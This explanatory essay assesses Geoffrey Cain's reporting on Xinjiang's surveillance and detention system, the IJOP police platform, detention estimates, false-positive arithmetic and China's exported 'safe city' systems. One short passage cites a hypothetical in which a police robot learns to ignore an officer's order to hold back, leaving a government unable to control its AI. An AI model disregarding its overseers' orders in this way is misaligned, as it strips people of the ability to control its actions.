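# Geoffrey Cain's warnings about authoritarian AI and the export of Chinese surveillance

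## Who Geoffrey Cain is and what he reported from Xinjiang

Geoffrey Cain is an American investigative journalist who writes about how authoritarian governments use new technology. His best-known book, *The Perfect Police State* (2021), describes the surveillance and mass detention of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, a region of western China with about 11 million Uyghurs. He has since cited Xinjiang as a warning of how artificial intelligence can serve totalitarian rule. He argues that Chinese companies sell similar tools to other governments, and that complacent democracies helped to build these tools.

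Cain came to the subject through his experience of other authoritarian states. He started out covering the Cambodian genocide tribunal and later spent time in North Korea, Russia and Turkey, he said in WETA's *The Perfect Police State*, a televised bookshop talk from 2021. The Foundation for American Innovation's short biography, *Geoffrey Cain*, adds that he was a correspondent for The Economist and wrote an earlier book, *Samsung Rising*. He later advised the House Foreign Affairs Committee as a fellow of TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, and in 2022 and 2023 he was a senior fellow at the foundation, a technology think tank. He did his Xinjiang reporting before this policy work, but he now speaks partly as an advocate.

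### The interviews

In *Techno-Authoritarianism*, his written testimony to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, Cain (2021) reported interviewing 168 people in China, Turkey and Kyrgyzstan between August 2017 and February 2021. He calls them Uyghur and Kazakh refugees, although his own list also includes diplomats, academics and Chinese officials. He last visited Xinjiang in December 2017, when the authorities detained him within three days and asked him to leave.

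Cain tells much of the story through three people. One of them, "Maysem" (a pseudonym), is a woman from Kashgar who was studying for a master's degree in Turkey. Cain said in the WETA talk that when she came home in the summer of 2016, an official told her that her studies abroad and heavy reading made her look suspicious, and that her family had to accept a government camera in the living room. Weekly interrogations followed. In September officials took her to a re-education class and, within hours, to a harsher detention centre. She got out after about a week with her mother's help and returned to Turkey.

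"Irfan", also a pseudonym, was a manager at a Chinese telecommunications firm in Urumqi, the regional capital, where he led teams installing surveillance cameras for the Ministry of Public Security. Yusupjan Ahmet, who had already gone public under his own name, said that China's Ministry of State Security had tortured and threatened his mother to make him spy on other Uyghurs, first in Afghanistan and then in Turkey. His handlers told him that a terrorist group had infiltrated the Uyghurs of Istanbul. He found no sign of it on any scale and defected in 2018. A gunman shot him in Istanbul in November 2020, but he survived.

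Testimony like this is good evidence of what the police asked, what people feared and how officials justified themselves, but weak evidence of scale, because Cain's interviewees were people who had got out and would talk. The historian Eric Schluessel writes in *A Review of "The Perfect Police State" by Geoffrey Cain* that most of them came to Cain through one man, the Uyghur activist Abduweli Ayup. Irfan left his company in 2015, before the police had the data platform at the centre of Cain's account, so he can describe the cameras from his own work but not that platform. Maysem was detained very early in the campaign, and in Cain's account officials and gossiping neighbours contributed at least as much to her detention as any software did.

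Cain spent three months with a professional fact-checker and another journalist, comparing the refugees' accounts with one another and with published research, satellite images, company press releases and Chinese-language media. This kind of check catches contradictions, but it can't confirm what happened when the three officers questioned Maysem.

### From scattered cameras to one platform

Cain says the system began in 2005 with Sky Net, the Chinese state's national camera surveillance programme. In the talk he had trouble defining Sky Net, because it was a collection of systems that officials had pieced together over the years. The police had begun connecting their records earlier. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the Golden Shield Project of about 2000, which set out to link police databases across the country, and a policing model that the ministry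 borrowed from Britain in 2003. Irfan's camera networks in Urumqi followed in the late 2000s.

In July 2009, protests in Urumqi against inequality and cultural restrictions turned into riots that killed 197 people, most of them Han Chinese, China's ethnic majority. From 2013, Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The government responded with more police and surveillance. According to Tom Miller's summary of the book in The Spectator's *The US tech companies behind China's mass surveillance*, Chinese firms replaced the old closed-circuit cameras with networked ones, matched faces against the national citizens' database, and collected data from the messaging services QQ and WeChat. By 2015, Xinjiang was experimenting with predictive policing, which uses data to identify people who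 may commit crimes and act against them beforehand.

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) first connected these pieces around 2016. This police data system combines records, camera footage and reports, and identifies people for officers to check or detain. In March 2016, China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, announced that it had won a contract for a big data programme to flag unusual behaviour and predict terrorism. Chen Quanguo, a hardliner who had run Tibet, became Xinjiang's party secretary the same year.

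Schluessel takes from the book that no single architect designed all this. The system grew haphazardly as security officials sought control and companies sought contracts, with Western firms supplying chips, investment and research. That seems right for the technology but less so for the camps, since evidence that came out after the book points to orders from the top. In ChinaFile in 2022, the researcher Adrian Zenz analysed a leaked speech from June 2018 in which China's minister of public security credited President Xi Jinping with ordering more staff, space and money for Xinjiang's detention facilities.

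### How the IJOP picks people out

Cain gives the examples of a resident who starts coming home through the back door and someone with the flu who is late for work one day. In his account, either event could lead to a police visit through a five-step process.

Cain says the system starts with data from police reports, camera surveillance, and criminal and court histories. Human Rights Watch found that it also draws on checkpoints, devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones, and records of parcel deliveries, petrol purchases and electricity use. Officers also enter what they learn on home visits, including a person's blood type and height to the centimetre.

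Former technology workers told Cain that a crude algorithm then searched the data for correlations and used them to predict who was likely to commit a crime. An alert, which Cain calls a "bump" or "nudge", goes to a local officer's phone, often without a clear reason. The officer questions the person, who may then face no further action, closer surveillance, or detention without charge.

The best independent test of this account is the police app itself. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. The app treats "often avoiding using the front door" as suspicious, which closely matches the account's detail about the back door. The details about the flu and the late arrival rest on Cain's interviews. The app also sends officers alerts like those in the account, called "investigative missions", each with a form to fill in.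 If a household has used an unusual amount of electricity, for instance, the officer picks an explanation from a menu, such as renovation or new appliances, and notes whether the police should look further.

The match is poorer on the second step. Much of what the researchers could see followed simple "if a, then b" rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. They had no password and never connected to the central servers, so they could not tell how much the platform also uses the kind of statistical prediction Cain's sources described. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who examined leaked documents for ICIJ, called it a machine-learning system that replaces human judgement. No outsider has seen enough of the platform to settle the question. Cain thinks the software is crude and that people fear it partly because they cannot work out what triggers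 it.

Leaked files cover the last step. ICIJ obtained four secret police bulletins from June 2017, one of which gives the results of a single week in southern Xinjiang. The platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. Officers sent 15,683 of them to camps, formally arrested 706, put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not yet find 5,508, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. Excluding those not found, close to nine in ten of the people flagged were sent to camps or arrested, and any questioning that took place cleared very few.

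People were often detained for slight reasons. Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The IJOP had flagged one woman, "Ms. T", for links to a sensitive country because of four phone calls with a foreign number in March 2017. It had recorded the length of each call to the second. When the researchers rang the number, her sister answered. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about a tenth of the people on the list, and accused none of that group of violence. *The Karakax List* analyses another leaked file, which covers 311 people who had all spent time in the camps. Every one of them had a relative who had gone abroad and not come back.

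The software was only partly responsible for this. An official who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that superiors set arrest quotas, and that he and his colleagues then began picking people up at random, including drunkards and quarrelsome neighbours. Police and other officials made the final decision, with no prosecutor or court involved.

In its assessment of 31 August 2022, the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) concluded that "serious human rights violations have been committed" in Xinjiang in the name of counter-terrorism, as quoted in WorldECR's *OHCHR report gives weight to Xinjiang human rights concerns* (2022). The office had begun work after receiving allegations from late 2017 onwards. It also found the allegations of torture and ill-treatment credible, according to the UN article reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *UN Assessment of Human Rights in Xinjiang,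 August 31, 2022* (2022). The assessment supports Cain's reporting on the treatment of detainees more than his reporting on the technology.

### Xinjiang since the book

Cain last observed the region himself in 2017, and the system has changed since. Zenz wrote in ChinaFile that by 2022 the street checks and heavy police presence had largely given way to less visible surveillance, and that courts had given many former camp inmates long prison sentences.

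Xinjiang's government has continued to buy surveillance technology. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group, of 346,298 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Of these, 112,077 came from Xinjiang's government between September 2020 and April 2025. The records include the label "untrustworthy persons", which also appears in the Aksu list, and a reference to an alarm for identifying people who are not Han. Tatlow and Feng say that the surveillance is still growing. Procurement records are better evidence of what officials wanted than of how well the technology works.

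SBS News' *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'* (2026) reports that detention facilities are expanding and that the authorities are believed to still hold hundreds of thousands of people. Yalkun Uluyol, a researcher who spoke to the broadcaster, has not heard from his father since 2018.

### Where the 1.8 million comes from

Cain told Congress in 2021 that about 1.8 million people had "languished" in the camps, but in the bookshop talk he said that 1.8 million were "currently being detained".

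The number is Zenz's, and it rose in stages. Early in 2018 Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, reported 120,000 detainees, citing a security official from Kashgar. Zenz then used a leaked table that counted about 892,000 detainees in 68 counties. According to MERICS, a German research institute on China, this study and a second one both used limited samples and found a detention rate of about 10 percent in at least some areas, or roughly a million people. In 2019 Zenz raised his estimate to 1.5 million and then, in November, to 1.8 million. Radio Free Asia's *Expert Says 1.8 Million Uyghurs, Muslim Minorities Held in Xinjiang's Internment Camps* quotes his final calculation of 1.6 million plus 177,000, or 1.777 million people, which is 15.4 percent of adults in the Turkic and Hui minorities.

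Cain omits qualifications that Zenz (2019) attached to the figure of 1.8 million in *Wash Brains, Cleanse Hearts*. Zenz called it a "speculative upper limit" and also gave a minimum of 900,000. Both figures cover everyone interned at any time since spring 2017, including those already released. Zenz had also warned, in Quartz's *More than 1 million Muslims are detained in China* (2019), that inflated estimates damage the credibility of people who report on the camps.

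Cain's proportions are also inconsistent. In 2021 he compared the 1.8 million to a minority population of about 11 million, which makes it about 16 percent. In 2023 he called it about one-tenth of the minority population, which would require a population of 18 million. One-tenth matches the older estimate of about a million, so he may have combined the share from one estimate with the total from another.

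Later evidence supports the general scale. Spreadsheets in the Xinjiang Police Files, which were taken from police networks and released in 2022, show that the authorities had interned or imprisoned more than 12 percent of adults in one mainly Uyghur county in 2018. This rate is between Zenz's lower and upper rates, though a single county in the south is weak evidence for the whole region. "Around a million or more, at one time or another" is a safer statement than Cain's.

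### The word "genocide"

Cain's position on whether China has committed genocide has varied. In the bookshop talk he called it "a raging debate". He described to Congress "the beginnings of genocide", through cultural erasure and forced sterilisation but without mass killing. He was firmest in an August 2021 interview with Sebastian Strangio of The Diplomat, where he said the sterilisation of women meant China had committed genocide under international law.

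The 1948 Genocide Convention lists measures to prevent births within a group, but it also requires an intent to destroy the group, in whole or in part. The dispute is over that intent. Cain infers it from what the policy would do to the Uyghur population. Others accept that the abuses took place but use a different term. Some experts prefer "cultural genocide", which the convention does not cover. Human rights groups use "crimes against humanity". Amnesty International's *Accountability needed for crimes against humanity in Xinjiang* (2022) uses the phrase in its title, and Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) applies it to a decade of severe repression. Governments have been more willing to call the abuses genocide. The United States did so in January 2021, and British MPs followed in April.

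China denies all of it. Its embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It said the camps were vocational training centres set up to prevent terrorism, and that trainees kept their personal freedom. But the camp manual that ICIJ published from the same leak requires double locks on dormitory doors and measures to prevent escape. The Geneva Observer's *Note verbale on China's position on the OHCHR Assessment of human rights* records that Beijing also "firmly opposed" the release of the UN assessment.

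### What reviewers made of the book

Kirkus Reviews gave *The Perfect Police State* a star. Schluessel's praise is more useful because he specializes in modern Chinese history. He admired Cain's choice of well-informed insiders as witnesses and thought Cain was careful not to assign motives to Chinese leaders without supporting documents.

Miller was more critical. He thought the book was mainly valuable for tying together what other reporters had found, and he liked its account of how Xinjiang became a laboratory for surveillance. But he found "a string of clangers", which he attributed to Cain's lack of experience in China. For example, Cain writes that China completed its "national revival" in 2020, when the target date is 2049, and he describes Uyghurs driving to the grocery store and buying six-packs of beer, as if they lived in the American Midwest. Miller also complained that the book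 never says whether China is committing genocide, a question Cain answered in interviews that summer.

Cain is sometimes careless elsewhere too. His testimony to Congress, for example, dates the book's publication a year too early. Most of these mistakes concern background details, but his handling of the 1.8 million figure is more serious because readers will repeat it. The app and the leaked files support his account of how the police watched people and chose whom to detain, with one major exception. They don't support his account of how much of the choosing was done by anything that could fairly be called artificial intelligence.

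## His claim that AI strengthens totalitarian rule even when it works badly

Cain's sources told him that the software in Xinjiang was poor. In the WETA talk, he said that technology workers who had worked on it didn't fully understand it, sometimes had bad data, and collected so much that nobody could tell the useful from the garbage. He thinks these flaws make the system more frightening, and he called the police state "perfect because of its imperfections". If the software were accurate, people would work out its rules and follow them to stay out of the camps. But it is too crude for anyone to learn what is safe, so everyone is afraid, and some people make up stories about their neighbours to seem trustworthy themselves.

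### The panopticon

Cain explains this fear through the panopticon, a prison design by the British philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A Uyghur assistant suggested the comparison to him in Xinjiang in 2017. The cells form a ring around a central guard post that the prisoners cannot see into. They can't tell whether the guard is watching, dozing or absent, so they behave as if he is always watching.

Bentham's prisoners know the rules and are unsure only whether anyone is looking, but the Uyghurs in Cain's account don't know the rules either. This adds to the fear, but it also weakens the reason to obey, because good behaviour is little use to someone who may be sent to a camp for using the back door. Cain's argument therefore holds only if the system works badly but not randomly, so that people still believe a devout or outspoken person runs a bigger risk than a quiet one. Informing on others then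 makes sense, because it is one of the few ways left to show loyalty.

In *How China perfected the police state*, a 2021 podcast interview, Roughol asked Cain whether the technology was really that advanced. Cain answered that perception was what counted. He said the government could release a metal elephant that wandered about and did nothing, and people would still fear it "because they've seen what this government is capable of". This is a large concession, because if a metal elephant would do, then the camps cause most of the fear and AI causes much less of it. AI adds a believable claim to watch everyone at once, which no government could make with guards alone.

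### Why a dragnet can live with false positives

Cain also told Roughol that "false positives don't matter" to the Chinese authorities. A false positive is a person whom a system wrongly flags as a threat. Even a good system would produce many of them. Suppose that 1,000 of a region's 11 million people are plotting violence, and that police software catches 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. The software would flag 990 plotters and about 550,000 people who are not plotting violence.

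| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 549,950 | 10,449,050 | 10,999,000 |

The software flags about 550,000 innocent people and 990 plotters, so only about one flagged person in 557 is a plotter. Plotters are so rare that a small error rate among millions of innocent people produces far more names than a high success rate among a thousand plotters. For even half of the flagged people to be plotters, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 11,000, instead of the current one in 20.

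These results would overwhelm a lawful police force. Its officers would have to look for evidence against each of 550,000 people and release those they couldn't charge, which would leave little time for other work. The courts would soon stop accepting the software's output as grounds for a search or an arrest.

A dragnet avoids these problems because it detains people first and needs no evidence. Cain gave the example of cameras that count 50 backpacks in the streets one day, up from 30 the day before. The police treat the rise as a sign of a bomb and send everyone with a backpack to a camp for a week. He said officials don't see detaining innocent people as a mistake, because a camp can make them loyal too. The leaked figures from June 2017 fit this description, since officers arrested nearly nine in ten of the flagged people they could find or sent them to camps.

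### Where Cain stands among views of AI risk

Cain worries about what people will do with the AI systems they control, while many others who worry about AI fear that advanced systems will escape human control. "We're not actually dealing with Terminator robots yet," he told Roughol. He leaves that possibility open, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

This difference affects what he thinks of cooperation with China. At a Beijing conference in June 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called on China to help shape safety rules for AI. Anyone who fears uncontrolled AI would naturally ask for this, since an accident in one country could harm every other. In his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China's AI Totalitarianism*, Cain (2023) called Altman's request "mind-boggling". Executives from Huawei and the voice-recognition company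 iFlytek also spoke at the conference, and the US government had sanctioned both companies over human rights abuses.

The two dangers may be connected. Weber (2025) suggests in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that a police robot that learns to pursue people efficiently might also learn to ignore an officer's order to hold back. A government that relies on AI to control its citizens could then lose control of the AI.

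Cain also suggests that AI could help such a government last longer. In the WETA talk he said that personality cults tend to consume themselves quickly and that President Xi Jinping's could not go on forever, but that an AI system which watched everyone might be the "Holy Grail" that kept one going. This was speculation, and his own evidence partly contradicts it. Secret files from Xinjiang leaked despite all the surveillance, and he took the leaks as a sign of serious discontent inside the system.

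### Evidence that the technology works

The best statistical evidence for Cain's claim comes from *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues). They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 and compared them with local police purchases of facial-recognition AI. They first looked at whether unrest led the police to buy more of it.

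When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area between a province and a county) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure normally varies, police purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. Because something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, the economists repeated the analysis using only the variation in unrest that local weather could predict. The effect was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

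It was harder to find out whether the AI then reduced unrest. The police buy more of it in troubled places, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. The economists used the weather again, checking whether conditions that make protest more likely led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter. When the police had built up both AI and high-resolution cameras, the cut was about half. Cameras alone had no such effect. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that the places with more AI were simply better run.

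The finding on unrest is less certain than the finding on purchases. In two of the four versions of the main test, it is significant only at the 10 percent level, a fairly loose standard. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think China's political stability comes mainly from AI. Their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 percent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so it is a weaker guide to the region Cain writes about.

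A bigger problem with using the study to support his thesis is that facial recognition works well. David Yang, one of the four economists, said in CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* that Chinese companies had six of the ten best algorithms in the US government's tests. Matching a face to a photograph is much easier than predicting that a stranger will turn violent. The study is good evidence that AI helps a dictatorship when it works, but it doesn't test Cain's more surprising claim that AI helps even when it works badly.

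### Informers and party organisation

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, attributes the effectiveness of China's surveillance mostly to people. For his book *The Sentinel State* (2024), he used local government yearbooks to piece together how the system works. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that 9.8 to 15.4 million people act as general informants, mostly without pay, not counting the specialised informants whom the police recruit. Party committees at every level coordinate the police with universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies. Around sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch a single target.

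Pei thinks the technology is easy to defeat. In *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), he said that a hat or mask can confuse a camera and that foil around a phone stops the police from tracking it. Informers are harder to evade, because nobody can be sure which colleague is one. He also said that the system watches known threats and has "no way of predicting or foreseeing unknown threats", although predictive policing is supposed to predict them.

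Pei has stronger evidence that surveillance depends on people than that technology matters little. Yearbooks cover the work of officials and informants, but the technical details are secret, and Pei says that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part works. He also accepts that technology makes China's system more effective than that of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Police in Shanghai, for example, can locate a traveller from Beijing as soon as she turns on her phone. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks, so the software seems to replace some human labour.

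Cain would probably agree with much of this, since informers are central to his account. He told Roughol that in Xinjiang's schools, teachers report on pupils and pupils on teachers. The disagreement is over why people inform. Cain thinks an unpredictable system terrifies them into it. But ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, notes that during Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution people had to accuse friends and relatives in public to avoid becoming targets themselves. Arbitrary punishment produced this behaviour without AI, so AI can't be necessary for it.

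### How complete the system is

ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, analyses some 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents for surveillance technology from 2004 to May 2020. It found that purchases grew rapidly, and that at least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought equipment in 2019 alone. It also found that the systems were fragmented. More than 8,500 separate state and party bodies had bought equipment, no single database held all the data, and a system could lose track of a person who crossed a county line. Local governments were still buying fewer cameras designed for facial recognition than other kinds. Chongxin county in Gansu province, for example, wanted nearly 400 new cameras in 2019 but listed only five as compatible with facial recognition.

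Batke and Ohlberg conclude that China has not built an all-seeing panopticon. This doesn't refute Cain's argument, which only requires people to believe that the state might see everything. Darren Byler, who studies surveillance of the Uyghurs, told ChinaFile that rumours in Xinjiang "make people think it's better than it really is". ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* also accept that the system needn't work perfectly to control people. Batke and Ohlberg's study has few procurement notices from Xinjiang, though, and such records show plans better than results.

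Cain's argument is weaker when he applies the panopticon to the whole country, as he did in the WETA talk. A panopticon only works on people who think about being watched. Pei told Cheung that most people in China are unaware of the surveillance, and that some who know about it don't mind if it prevents crime. In a 2019 online survey by a Beijing research centre, about two-thirds of respondents agreed that facial recognition had made places such as public transport and schools safer, although 57 percent worried that someone could track their movements. The respondents had chosen to take part, so these figures are only a rough guide. Some officials even asked suppliers for equipment that was easier to conceal, whereas Bentham wanted people to know they could be watched.

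### When false positives become expensive

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) challenge the idea that an authoritarian state can ignore its mistakes. Any predictive system needs a threshold, a level of suspicion above which it marks someone as risky. If officials lower it, they catch more opponents but also punish more innocent people, who may turn against the government. Better software doesn't remove this trade-off, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials manipulate the figures their superiors judge them by.

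Their example is China's "zero covid" policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. After protests broke out across the country in November 2022, Beijing relaxed the rules on 7 December. The example is imperfect because the lockdowns confined whole neighbourhoods, not just people an algorithm had picked out. But it shows that a government can face consequences for mistreating innocent people if there are enough of them.

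At the invented example's error rate of 5 percent, a region of 11 million people would have about 550,000 false positives. China has interned around a million or more people in Xinjiang at one time or another. The same error rate among China's 1.4 billion people would produce 70 million false positives. Pei told China Leadership Monitor that the two main blacklists hold between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, and that the system could be overwhelmed if another 1 percent of the population, or 14 million people, joined protests or other anti-government activity. False positives in Xinjiang don't matter to the state because they fall mostly on minorities whom the rest of the country has not defended. Cain's argument fits Xinjiang well, but it doesn't support his statement to the Senate that AI totalitarianism is "a fact of daily life" for everyone in China.

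The state also still fails to anticipate some crowds. Weber describes how tens of thousands of students in Henan province took up cycling through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng in 2024. The authorities had weeks to watch them with cameras and drones, but the scale of the rides still shocked them.

### "Crude" and "most sophisticated"

In 2021 Cain described "crude algorithms", and in 2023 he told the Senate subcommittee that China had "the world's most sophisticated and terrifying surveillance state". He had already made both claims in a 2021 interview with Roughol, so the difference doesn't show that he changed his mind or that the technology improved. In that interview he called Xinjiang the world's most sophisticated surveillance state, and a few minutes later said that the inner workings were "actually not that strong".

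Both statements can be true if they refer to different things. China collects enormous amounts of data and is very good at recognising faces, but it may still be bad at predicting who will commit a crime. Cain never quite draws this distinction, and his Senate testimony leaves out the crude algorithms. He wrote there that police cameras covered "every possible square inch" of Xinjiang. The documents that ChinaFile studied show oppressive surveillance, but they don't support that claim. In 2017 Shawan, a mostly Han county in northern Xinjiang that is somewhat smaller than Connecticut, had 484 cameras in its monitoring systems. A feasibility study proposed 4,791, of which 70 would recognise faces, and 50 of those would go in mosques.

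The exaggeration also conflicts with his own theory. If the system gets its power from people overestimating it, then overstating its abilities helps the people who run it. Anastasopoulos and Lian recommend that supporters of democracy instead demystify the technology and call the "panopticon bluff".

### The forecast about generative AI

In his 2023 testimony, Cain also said that chatbots could help ordinary people produce large amounts of material challenging official propaganda, and might spread stories of the Tiananmen Square massacre past the censors. But he expected the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to coerce and co-opt Chinese companies and turn generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, into "a tool of state oppression". In April that year, China's internet regulator had published draft rules requiring chatbots to follow "socialist core values".

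He was largely right about censorship. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that providers of generative AI in China must now verify users' identities, control content, and have people review politically sensitive functions. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, users found that it would not discuss Tiananmen. But DeepSeek had published the model behind the chatbot, and the American company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer such questions. The party has much more control over chatbot services inside China than over copies of Chinese models elsewhere.

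The evidence on policing is thinner. Weber says the latest language models, especially DeepSeek's, can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie, and can suggest where to send patrols. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as recommend them, and chose Wuyishan and Yichang to try it first. People there still set the goals and approve the important decisions. Weber's most alarming scene, in which AI agents bar protesters from public transport and put them through daily indoctrination, is hypothetical.

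Cain's forecast is therefore closer to coming true for censorship than for policing. The police uses Weber describes would mainly help officers find someone they are already looking for. They would do little to identify future dissidents, because real threats would still be rare and even a small error rate would flag huge numbers of innocent people.

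## Whether exported safe city systems spread the Xinjiang model

In his 2021 testimony to Congress, Cain warned that Chinese companies were selling Xinjiang's surveillance technology around the world. He pointed to "safe city" systems, packages of cameras, analysis software and command centres that governments buy for policing. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, is the largest supplier.

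### What a safe city contract supplies

The main part of a safe city system is a police platform that combines camera footage with criminal records and other government databases, as the political scientist Sheena Greitens explains in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020). Software may also recognise faces and number plates, and officers monitor the results from a command centre. In its marketing, Huawei promises "advance prevention" of crime. Several companies often supply parts of one system, and some cities mix Chinese and Western products.

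The Philippines agreed to a large system in November 2018, during a visit by President Xi. It was to have 12,000 cameras and a centre linking the national police, the emergency phone line, and the fire and prison services. The agreement set targets of cutting crime by 15 percent and improving response times by 25 percent. A Chinese state bank was to lend about 94 percent of the roughly $400 million cost.

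Xinjiang's IJOP is a similar platform, although it also flags people for officers to investigate. A flag was dangerous because of what the police did next. A safe city contract doesn't supply the home visits, arrest quotas or camps, so a government that bought only the cameras and software would have to set those up itself.

The closest thing to a direct link with Xinjiang is a gift to Uganda. In 2015 China's ambassador gave President Yoweri Museveni a system of 20 cameras for the capital, Kampala. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a 2025 study by Carter and Carter, quotes a project record comparing the system to one that had improved "the efficiency of Uighur police" in Urumqi.

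### How Cain's argument works

Cain argues that Chinese companies refined their tools in Xinjiang and then took them abroad. Governments with few checks on their power buy these tools to fight crime, then use them against their opponents. Chinese law also lets Beijing demand any data the companies hold. Cain told Roughol that half the world might one day use Chinese surveillance technology while the other half imposed sanctions on it.

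Xinjiang was only one part of the Chinese policing that shaped exported safe city systems. Huawei worked with the Chinese company Megvii on facial recognition for Xinjiang, and Chinese AI companies that win police contracts at home become more likely to export. But Huawei began marketing safe cities abroad in 2010, about six years before Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) existed.

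Cain has become more suspicious of the buyers. In 2021 he told Congress that there was "nothing wrong with adopting technologies that can stop crime", and that the danger was what authoritarian governments might do with them. He also quoted Greitens's finding that countries with high crime rates were more likely to buy. In 2023 he told the Senate subcommittee that fighting crime was usually a "guise", and that in reality the systems had equipped governments to spy on dissidents. The later claim needs evidence of how governments used the systems, but he gave none in that testimony, and his only cases are the two he described in 2021.

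### Tashkent's 883 cameras

Cain said Uzbekistan had announced a deal with Huawei for 883 cameras in Tashkent, the capital, to "digitally manage political affairs". He told Roughol that the phrase came from a government statement. The same number and phrase appear in a 2019 article in The Diplomat by the researcher Yau Tsz Yan, which may be where he found them. Yau doesn't say who used the phrase, and the cameras seem to predate Huawei's deal. The existing system detected traffic offences such as speeding. The quotation is therefore weak evidence of the Uzbek government's intentions.

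The size of the deal is also uncertain. Yau reports that Huawei signed a $1 billion agreement to expand surveillance. The Jamestown Foundation's *Tracking the Digital Component of the BRI in Central Asia, Part One* describes what may be the same $1 billion as a Chinese pledge to invest in digital government, telemedicine, telecommunications and the local IT industry.

The network has grown. The Uzbek news site Kun.uz reported in *“Safe City” project implementation in Tashkent to be completed in 2020* (2019) that government agencies had to connect their information systems to the network. By January 2026 the safe city platform had 42,750 "intelligent" cameras and 13 data centres, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *President reviews activities of Tashkent city Security Service* (2026). The camera figure appears to be a national total, so it isn't comparable with the 883 in Tashkent.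 The president's office doesn't name the supplier, but Huawei is still involved. Officials from the interior ministry's safe city centre visited Huawei's Uzbek office in 2025 to discuss data storage and AI, according to the government website Gov.uz (2025).

None of these accounts describes the police using the cameras against opponents, although officials would be unlikely to publicize it if they did. Uzbekistan is good evidence that authoritarian governments want such systems, but it offers little evidence so far of how they use them.

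### Huawei's engineers in Uganda

The evidence of political spying is much stronger in Uganda. In August 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped the government spy on its opponents. As Carter and Carter retell it, the police had put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become a leading opposition politician. They then turned to Huawei engineers who shared their office, and the engineers helped them intercept his encrypted messages and track his location. Huawei denied the allegation.

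Cain gave Congress a slightly different account, in which the Ugandan government got into the phones and Facebook pages of opposition bloggers. He may have confused Uganda with Zambia, where Huawei engineers reportedly helped the security forces track journalists.

In either version, the spying involved phones and help from engineers, not street cameras. A government could spy this way without a safe city system, although having the supplier's staff on site makes it easier.

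Huawei seems to have made an existing Ugandan policy more effective. Uganda gave itself the power to monitor private communications in 2010, five years before the ambassador presented the Kampala cameras. It bought a $126 million facial-recognition system from Huawei in 2019 and passed another law against online speech in 2022.

### Who buys the technology

Two cases can't show a worldwide pattern, so researchers have tried to count the sales. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a 2019 brief from the American think tank CSIS, covers only Huawei's agreements. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) includes exporters from every country. These two studies and those by Greitens and by Carter and Carter reach different conclusions about whether less democratic countries buy more.

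| Study | What it counts | Do less democratic countries buy more? |
|---|---|---|
| Greitens | Chinese policing platforms in at least 80 countries, 2008–2019 | Little correlation |
| CSIS | 73 Huawei agreements in 52 countries, up to September 2019 | 71 percent are in countries rated "partly free" or "not free" |
| Beraja and colleagues | 1,636 surveillance AI deals, 250 of them Chinese, 2008–2021 | Yes, relative to other advanced technologies |
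| Carter and Carter | 153 Huawei projects of all kinds in 64 countries, 2000–2017 | No, after allowing for population, income and Chinese aid |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The projects Carter and Carter studied are mostly telecommunications networks, which almost every government wants. CSIS's figure doesn't show how many countries of each kind could have bought a system, and it includes preliminary agreements that may never have led to a purchase. Greitens found that high crime and strategic importance to China both made a purchase more likely, but her report doesn't include the calculations.

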